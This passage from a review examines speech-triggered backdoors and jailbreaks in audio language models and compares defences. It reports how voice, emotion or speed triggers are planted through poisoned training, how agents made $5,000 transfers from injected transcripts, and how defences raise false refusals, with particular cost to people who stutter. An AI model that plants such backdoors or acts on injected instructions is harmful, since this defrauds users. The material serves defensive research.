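| Noise | 82.0% | 98.0% | 86.0% | 88.7% |
| Accent | 34.3% | 40.7% | 78.2% | 51.1% |
| Volume | 6.2% | 5.2% | 3.4% | 4.9% |

Without the trigger, the models with a speed or emotion backdoor still refused at least 97.9% of harmful requests, so an ordinary safety test would probably miss the backdoor. The training error also looked much the same as in normal training. The emotion trigger needed the fewest altered examples and worked more than 90% of the time when 3% of the training examples were altered.

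Volume failed as a trigger at every share the researchers tried. Lin and colleagues conclude that the models' sound encoders are less sensitive to it. This would make sense for software that has to recognise the same words from near and far. The result doesn't rule out a trigger based on changes in loudness within a sentence, which matter more to human listeners.

The accent trigger is weaker than its average suggests. On AdvBench, another collection of requests, the models gave harmful answers 53% of the time when the trigger was present. Without it, they refused only about 55% of the requests, so if every request they didn't refuse counts as a harmful answer, the accent added only about 8 points. The training seems to have weakened the models' refusals in general, with little connection to the accent.

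The perfect score for emotion may not carry over to a person who simply sounds angry, because Lin and colleagues' formula describes the emotion trigger as a quiet signal added to the recording, much like their noise trigger. Speed is easier for a speaker to control, but it poses a problem for the attacker because people who naturally talk fast or slowly might set off the backdoor by accident. The tests without a trigger used unaltered recordings, so they don't show how often this would happen. None of the five triggers was a pause or a filler.

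Removing everything except speech from the audio helps against only some of these triggers. When the researchers did this with software, the noise trigger's success rate dropped to about 1%, but the speed trigger still worked 83% of the time and the emotion trigger 76%.

To plant one of these backdoors, an attacker has to alter part of the training data or the model itself, and someone must later supply the trigger. Lin and colleagues assume the attacker has full access to the model but no control over how its developers train it. The measured result was that the models gave a harmful answer instead of refusing, and they had no tools to act with.

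### Where the trigger lodges

Developers often build an audio language model from parts that other people have trained, so it matters which part holds the backdoor. In *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025) examined a system made up of a sound encoder, a connector that converts the encoder's output, and a small language model. Their trigger was the click of a typewriter, so the results may differ for a vocal cue.

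They gave the backdoor two targets. In one, the click made the system replace the transcript with "This is a malicious sentence", and in the other it made the system label any speaker as angry. They then trained different parts of the system on the altered data.

| Parts trained on altered data | Wrong transcript | False "angry" label |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 99.2% | 93.7% |
| Encoder only | 95.9% | 90.1% |
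| Connector only | 59.0% | 85.3% |
| Language model only | 0% | 57.1% |
| Encoder, reused in a system that was then trained on clean data | 0% | 63.5% |

The encoder can hold the backdoor almost by itself, since everything the system learns about the sound passes through it. But protecting the encoder was not enough. When Fortier and colleagues kept it clean and trained the other two parts on altered data, each attack still worked 91% of the time.

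The last row represents an attacker who publishes a poisoned encoder for others to download. After the new owner trained the other parts on clean data, the false transcripts disappeared, and so did similar backdoors for the speaker's age and gender. The false emotion label often survived. Fortier and colleagues suggest that this is because emotion labels are less clear-cut, so "angry" remains a plausible answer for many recordings.

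That exception could affect a cue-reading agent that relies on ready-made software to label emotions. A false label could then reach the language model even though the transcript was correct and the speaker was calm. In the Hear2Act experiment, false labels changed how often text models found the best option for a user. But nobody has used a backdoor to produce such labels and then traced their effect on an agent's actions.

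### When the trigger is a person's own voice

All the triggers so far require somebody to change the sound when the system is in use. *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement by making one person's natural voice the trigger. The attacker needs some public recordings of the victim and access to the model's fine-tuning, a later round of training that adapts it to a task. The victim then sets off the backdoor just by talking.

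The training has two stages. The model first learns to tell 251 speakers apart, which makes it easier for the model to use the speaker's identity. It then learns to give the response the attacker wants when it hears the victim's voice, and correct responses to other people. The main victim in the tests was the actress Judi Dench. The researchers trained the model on two minutes of real recordings of her and 18 minutes from a voice-cloning program, then tested it on real recordings from other sessions.

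In the simplest version, the medium-sized Whisper model transcribed 90.2% of Dench's clips as "I am hacked", along with 1.7% of clips from other people. For four other actors, the success rate was between 50% and 68%. Telephone-quality sound reduced Dench's rate to 53%, with large differences between training runs.

A subtler version reversed the meaning of what she said by adding or removing "not". It worked on 35% of the clips where such an edit was possible. The first training stage mattered much more here, since the rate was only 12.6% without it. A changed "not" would be harder to notice than "I am hacked", but this model also made more mistakes in everyone else's transcripts.

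Krčo and colleagues then tested whether a backdoor could make an agent take a wrong action. They trained speech models to add a request for a $5,000 bank transfer to the transcript of anything Dench said, and passed the transcripts to agents with simulated banking tools. Whisper added the request to 93.2% of her clips. Given these altered transcripts, Claude Opus made the transfer 82.3% of the time, Claude Sonnet 70.8%, GPT-4o 57.3% and Claude Haiku 47.9%.

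Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of how often her speech would end in a transfer. The result is about 0.77 for Opus (0.932 × 0.823) and 0.45 for Haiku (0.932 × 0.479). The agents themselves were not backdoored. They received a transcript that seemed to contain an instruction from their user, and they often followed it. Anyone who read the transcript could see the added request but could not tell from the text that her voice had caused it.

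The researchers measured a wrong action caused by a vocal trigger, but the trigger is who is speaking, and her tone probably has little to do with it. They also disguised the voices of two other victims, Dev Patel and Naomi Watts, with a method that changes the character of a voice but keeps its rhythm, pace and intonation. On Whisper, the backdoor's success rate fell from 55% to 7% for Patel and from 66% to 3% for Watts. If prosody had been the main trigger, the disguise should have made much less difference.

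An attacker might try to combine the two designs, so that a speech model adds the transfer request whenever somebody speaks slowly or hesitates. Lin and colleagues' results suggest that a model can learn speed as a trigger, and the banking test shows that agents often act on an altered transcript. No published experiment appears to have tested these steps together. Such a backdoor would be harder to hide than one triggered by a single voice, because many people hesitate when they talk about money, and each unexpected transfer could prompt an investigation.

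## Which defences exist, and whom do they burden?

Developers can discard the voice, screen it for signs of an attack, train the model on varied speech, or limit what tone can change. Most published tests measure whether a defence stops harmful answers, so readers usually have to infer its effect on a faked hesitation. The burdens are better documented, and many fall on people with speech that voice systems already handle badly.

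### Using only the transcript

If the language model receives only a transcript, a panicked voice can't weaken its refusals unless the panic changes the transcript. Qwen2-Audio complied with only 4.2% of the typed requests in *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs*, so an accurate transcript would remove most of that attack's effect.

Transcribing speech before it reaches the model does much less against attacks that rely on the words. In *AEGIS*, Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026) put a Whisper transcription step in front of Qwen2-Audio and tested it on three collections of spoken attacks. On attacks built from dialogue among several speakers, unsafe answers fell from 42.5% to 3.2%. On another collection, which includes disguised and multilingual requests, unsafe answers rose from 16.7% to 31.1%. Perhaps the model understood some of these requests better as text and so gave fuller answers.

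The main drawback is that the agent loses honest signals, such as the fear in a bank customer's voice or the doubt that helped the models in Hear2Act once it was written down. The agent also depends completely on its speech recogniser, which makes more mistakes with some speakers than with others.

### Screening the speech and the reply

Qian and Li tested a screening system called Pro-Guard in a small pilot. It combines how risky the words are, how unusual the delivery is, and signs of risk in the model's processing or reply. The full version needs the probabilities the model gives each possible next token, which many commercial services don't provide. A lighter version doesn't need them.

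The table compares Pro-Guard with three other defences on Qwen2-Audio. The attack used six deliveries of each harmful request. False refusals are refusals of harmless emotional speech, measured on 500 recordings.

| Defence | How it works | Attack success rate | False refusals | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 46.3% | Not reported | |
| TDNF | Adds random noise to the recording | 14.7% | 8.4% | 50 ms |
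| Immune | Steers the model towards safer wording as it answers | 12.6% | 4.6% | 350 ms |
| SmoothGuard | Combines the answers to several noisy copies | 9.5% | 4.0% | 420 ms |
| Pro-Guard-Lite | Screens the speech and the reply | 6.3% | 2.8% | 180 ms |
| Pro-Guard-Full | Also uses the model's token probabilities | 3.2% | 2.0% | 280 ms |

Pro-Guard has the best figures, but the differences are small. If the defended tests used the same 95 requests, 6.3% is six successes and 3.2% is three. Pro-Guard-Lite uses Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier that also served as one of the three judges of whether an answer was harmful. If it wrongly labels an answer safe, that answer can get past the defence and also gain a vote as harmless.

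Attackers who adapted to Pro-Guard raised their success rate from the low single digits to the low teens. Qian and Li give no exact figure and describe the results as pilot evidence. Discarding the voice might have protected the model about as well, given the 4.2% attack success rate for typed requests, so the reason to use Pro-Guard is that it lets the model keep using tone.

Even a low rate of false refusals can affect many people when attacks are rare. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 harmless emotional calls and 10 attacks. At the pilot's rates, Pro-Guard-Lite would refuse 280 of the harmless callers and stop about four attacks that would otherwise have worked. The model might have refused some of those 280 callers without any defence, but the pilot doesn't report how often that happened.

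The refusal rate also depends on which harmless requests the researchers choose. When Liao and colleagues used harmless requests that sound dangerous, Qwen2-Audio refused 36.8% of them even without a defence. Pro-Guard's 2.8% may therefore be far too low an estimate for an agent that receives many such requests.

A filter that mainly catches explicit requests may do nothing to stop attacks that rely on how a request is spoken. In their comparison of ten open models, Feng and colleagues tested an input filter called VoiceShield and a written instruction to be careful. VoiceShield lowered the attack success rate from 17.6% to 0.4% for harmful requests stated plainly, but only from 45.8% to 44.1% for the attack that searched through different voices and languages.

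The written instruction lowered that rate to 9.8%, but the models then refused 46.1% of harmless requests, up from 17.1%. In Liao and colleagues' tests, however, a similar instruction raised the share of unsafe answers from 16.7% to 27.0% on one collection of attacks.

AEGIS, Liao and colleagues' own defence, works inside the model. They found that the middle layers often still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones even when the model went on to comply. A small classifier therefore reads a middle layer and gives a risk score g between 0 and 1. If g is high enough, added components change the numbers h in later layers to make a refusal more likely:

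new h = h + α × g × B(A(h))

A and B are small grids of trained numbers, and α sets the strength of the change, so a riskier request gets a larger change. Across six models, AEGIS lowered unsafe answers from 17.9% to 0.4% and raised refusals of harmless requests by an average of 6.3 percentage points. In a test on Qwen2-Audio, AEGIS, which uses the components selectively, raised these refusals by 5.3 points, compared with 21.9 points when the components were left on for every request.

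Liao and colleagues reported no separate result for tone of voice and did not test attackers who adapt to the defence. AEGIS also needs access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a closed model can't add it.

### Training on the same words in different voices

Training could teach a model to refuse a harmful request no matter how someone says it. The training set would include each harmful request spoken in many different ways, always followed by a refusal, and harmless requests spoken in the same ways, followed by normal help. Without the harmless requests, the model could learn to refuse anyone who sounds frightened.

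Qian and Li recommend including varied deliveries in safety training, and Feng and colleagues, in their 2025 study of emotional speech, call for training that makes models more robust to emotion. Neither team tested its proposal. No published study appears to have trained a model in either way and then measured how much tone still affects its refusals or tool calls.

AEGIS gives some idea of how well such training might carry over to unfamiliar attacks. Unsafe answers averaged 0.4% when training included examples from the collection used for testing, and 2.6% when it left that collection out. But one model, Voxtral Small, gave unsafe answers to 10.3% of the attacks in one omitted collection and 13.2% in another. A model trained on panicked and angry voices might likewise fail on a soothing one.

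Developers would also have to limit such training to harmful requests, because a model that ignored tone everywhere would miss the fear in a customer's voice, which is a reason to check the transfer they asked for.

Training on varied speech has clearer results in speech recognition. *Stuttering-Aware Automatic Speech Recognition for Indonesian Language* (2026) added repetitions, drawn-out sounds and fillers to fluent text, turned it into synthetic speech, and trained Whisper on the result. Whisper then recognised stuttered speech more accurately. Training on stuttered speech alone worked better than mixing in fluent speech, even when the test speech was fluent. Such training makes the transcript more accurate but doesn't stop a later component from treating hesitation as doubt.

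### Letting tone raise a question

In a more cautious design, the agent may ask a question because of the user's tone, but never approves or cancels an action because of it. A faked hesitation can then cause only an unnecessary question, and the agent gives no extra trust to a firm voice. In Hear2Act, Liu and colleagues similarly recommend using evidence from the voice to support clarification, but not to override what users plainly say or to settle high-stakes decisions without confirmation.

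*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a system that decides when a robot should ask for help. A language model proposes four actions, and KnowNo adds a fifth option for anything not listed. The model gives each option a probability. The robot acts if only one option remains plausible and asks a person if several do.

KnowNo sets the cut-off for "plausible" with a method called conformal prediction. The researchers collect N situations in which they know the right action, typically 400. For each, they calculate a score:

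score = 1 − probability the model gave the right action

Ren and colleagues sort the scores from lowest to highest and choose an acceptable failure rate, ε. The score at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, becomes q, and the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q. With N = 400 situations and a failure rate of 15%, q is the 341st score. In practice, they adjust the position slightly to allow for an unlucky choice of situations.

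Suppose q is 0.8, so an option needs a probability of at least 20% to count as plausible. Somebody tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. If the model gives the plastic bowl 55% and the metal bowl 30%, both qualify, so the robot asks which one to use. If it gives the plastic bowl 90%, only that bowl qualifies, and the robot goes ahead.

In tests with a real robot in an office kitchen, KnowNo completed 76% of tasks and asked for help in 67% of trials. Without help, the robot completed 51%. The benefit was large, but a robot that asks for help that often would annoy many people.

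The method's statistical guarantee applies only if new situations resemble the 400 examples and people answer the robot correctly, so an attacker who answers the robot's question can break the guarantee. It does not cover how often the robot will ask. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) tested KnowNo and other methods on 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks, each with a clear and an ambiguous version. All the methods performed poorly, and the researchers concluded that a model's probabilities are likely a poor measure of its uncertainty. The tests used older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

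KnowNo detects ambiguous instructions, but it doesn't detect doubt in the speaker's voice. "Turn left at the cafe" describes one action however hesitantly somebody says it, so KnowNo would usually go ahead without asking. A designer could make it also ask when the speaker sounds hesitant.

Sun and colleagues argue that a robot that has to act quickly can't always ask questions. They present Beyond Text as a complement to KnowNo, which they say doesn't allow for unreliable human input. Their objection is strong for directions, because a speaker who doesn't know the way can't give a better answer when asked again. It is much weaker for a payment, because the customer knows how much they want to send. A robot using Beyond Text still asks questions, and the main difference is whom it asks.

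### Who is misheard and who is doubted

The recogniser may get words wrong when people stutter, speak with certain accents or are under stress, and the agent may discount their words even when the recogniser gets them right. Researchers have measured the first risk much more thoroughly than the second.

The usual measure is the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words in the correct transcript

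*From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* (Lea, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested one of Apple's speech recognition systems with recordings from 91 people who stutter. *What Counts as an Error?* (Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki, 2026) tested 11 recognisers on interviews with people who stutter. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) compared nine recognisers across accents, ethnic groups and first languages.

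| Speakers | Recogniser | Word error rate | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with a moderate to severe stutter | Apple's system | 25.4% | 9.9% after adjustments |
| People who stutter, in interviews | Whisper Large v3 | 16.1% | 1.9% on clear read speech, in another study |
| People with an Indian accent | Whisper Large v3 | 19.0% | 11.0% for the whole collection |
| Black Americans | Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 8.5% | 2.8% for white Americans |

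The rows come from different recordings, so they don't show which group has the most trouble. The comparison by ethnicity is the cleanest because everyone read from the same set of sentences. Black speakers had the highest error rate with all nine recognisers, although the gap between Black and white speakers was small with Whisper Large v3.

Pauses can widen these gaps. Ginjala and colleagues inserted silence lasting a quarter of each recording's length. With the small version of Whisper, the error rate for speakers with African accents rose to 4.2 times its original level, while it barely changed for Canadian speakers. The gap narrowed again with longer silences. Beyond Text uses a Whisper model of the same size, so when a speaker with an African accent pauses, the robot might treat them as unsure and also mishear more of their words. Two newer families of recognisers, Qwen3-ASR and Canary,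 handled added silence well.

The choice of recogniser also affects how much evidence of hesitation reaches the language model. Toyin and colleagues scored each recogniser against the words the speaker intended and against everything the speaker said, including repetitions. NVIDIA's Canary was best at recovering the intended words, with a 13.9% error rate. Another NVIDIA model was best at transcribing everything said, with a 17.2% error rate, but its error rate on the intended words was 27.4%. Canary would suit a bank better, because a repeated syllable is no reason to question a payment. With the other model, an agent that looks for doubt in the transcript might find more signs of hesitation, many of them misleading.

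Counting a speaker's disfluencies is a poor way to predict how much trouble they will have with speech recognition. In *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition* (2026), recognition accuracy was 73% to 78% on interrupted or repeated phrases but 30% to 56% on interrupted or repeated words. The speaker with the most disfluencies had a roughly average number of transcription errors.

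No published test appears to have measured how often an agent that listens for vocal cues wrongly doubts people who stutter or speak a second language. The design of Beyond Text suggests this could happen often. A block, in which a person who stutters can't get a sound out, can lengthen a phrase and cause a sudden drop in loudness, and its robot treats both as signs of doubt. For people under stress, the closest evidence is Pro-Guard's false refusals of emotional speech, but those refusals don't measure how often an agent would doubt a correct instruction.

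Small differences in treatment add up. Suppose an agent asks an extra question whenever an order sounds hesitant, which happens with 10% of a fluent customer's orders and 80% of the orders from a customer who stutters. Over 20 orders, the fluent customer would answer two extra questions and the customer who stutters would answer 16. If the agent refused hesitant orders instead, the customer who stutters would hardly be able to use it.

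Comparing a person's voice with how they usually sound would only partly help. In Lea and colleagues' survey of 61 people who stutter, 40 said their speech changed from day to day, and 34 said it changed within a day. Automatically detecting stuttering to make an exception for it is also unreliable. *Cripping AI* (2026) points out that people who stutter can sound fluent by replacing words they would block on, while a deliberate pause can be mistaken for a stutter.

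Some remedies don't require judging the speaker. Lea and colleagues adjusted the point at which Apple's system stops listening, which reduced interruptions by 79.1% but made users wait longer for a reply. Some phones let users hold down a button while they speak and release it to mark the end of the command, so no timer is needed.

### One hesitant transfer under each defence

Suppose a customer who stutters tells a bank's voice agent, "Send fif- fifty euros to Robert", with a long pause before "fifty". The customer is sure of the amount and the name. The table compares this customer with a thief who has got into someone else's account and speaks calmly, and with a customer who is being forced to pay. The outcomes in the table follow from each defence's design, and nobody has tested the defences side by side.

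| Defence | Customer who stutters | Calm thief | Frightened customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | Sends 50 euros if the transcript is right | Sends the money | Sends the money |
| Screening for unusual delivery | May refuse the transfer | Sends the money | May refuse the transfer |
| Training to ignore delivery | Sends 50 euros if it hears the amount correctly | Sends the money | Sends the money |
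| Tone can prompt a question | Asks, then sends 50 euros after a "yes" | Sends the money without asking | Asks, but the customer may feel forced to say "yes" |
| Every transfer needs confirmation | Asks, then sends 50 euros after a "yes" | Asks, and the thief says "yes" | Asks, but the customer may feel forced to say "yes" |

None of these defences stops the calm thief, because nothing in the thief's voice seems wrong. Confirming every transfer would stop the thief only if the answer had to come through something the thief doesn't control, such as the customer's banking app. Confirming every transfer would also treat everyone equally, because the question would depend on the payment, not the voice. Reading back "50 euros to Robert" also lets the customer catch a misheard amount. The bank could still use tone for other purposes, such as passing a frightened customer to staff who can ask whether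 they are safe.

Confirming every instruction would make less sense for a robot finding its way through a building. A wrong turn in an empty corridor delays the robot by a minute, so it could follow a hesitant "turn left" and check the next sign. If the turn led to a staircase or a busy loading bay, the robot should check the route first, however sure the speaker sounded.
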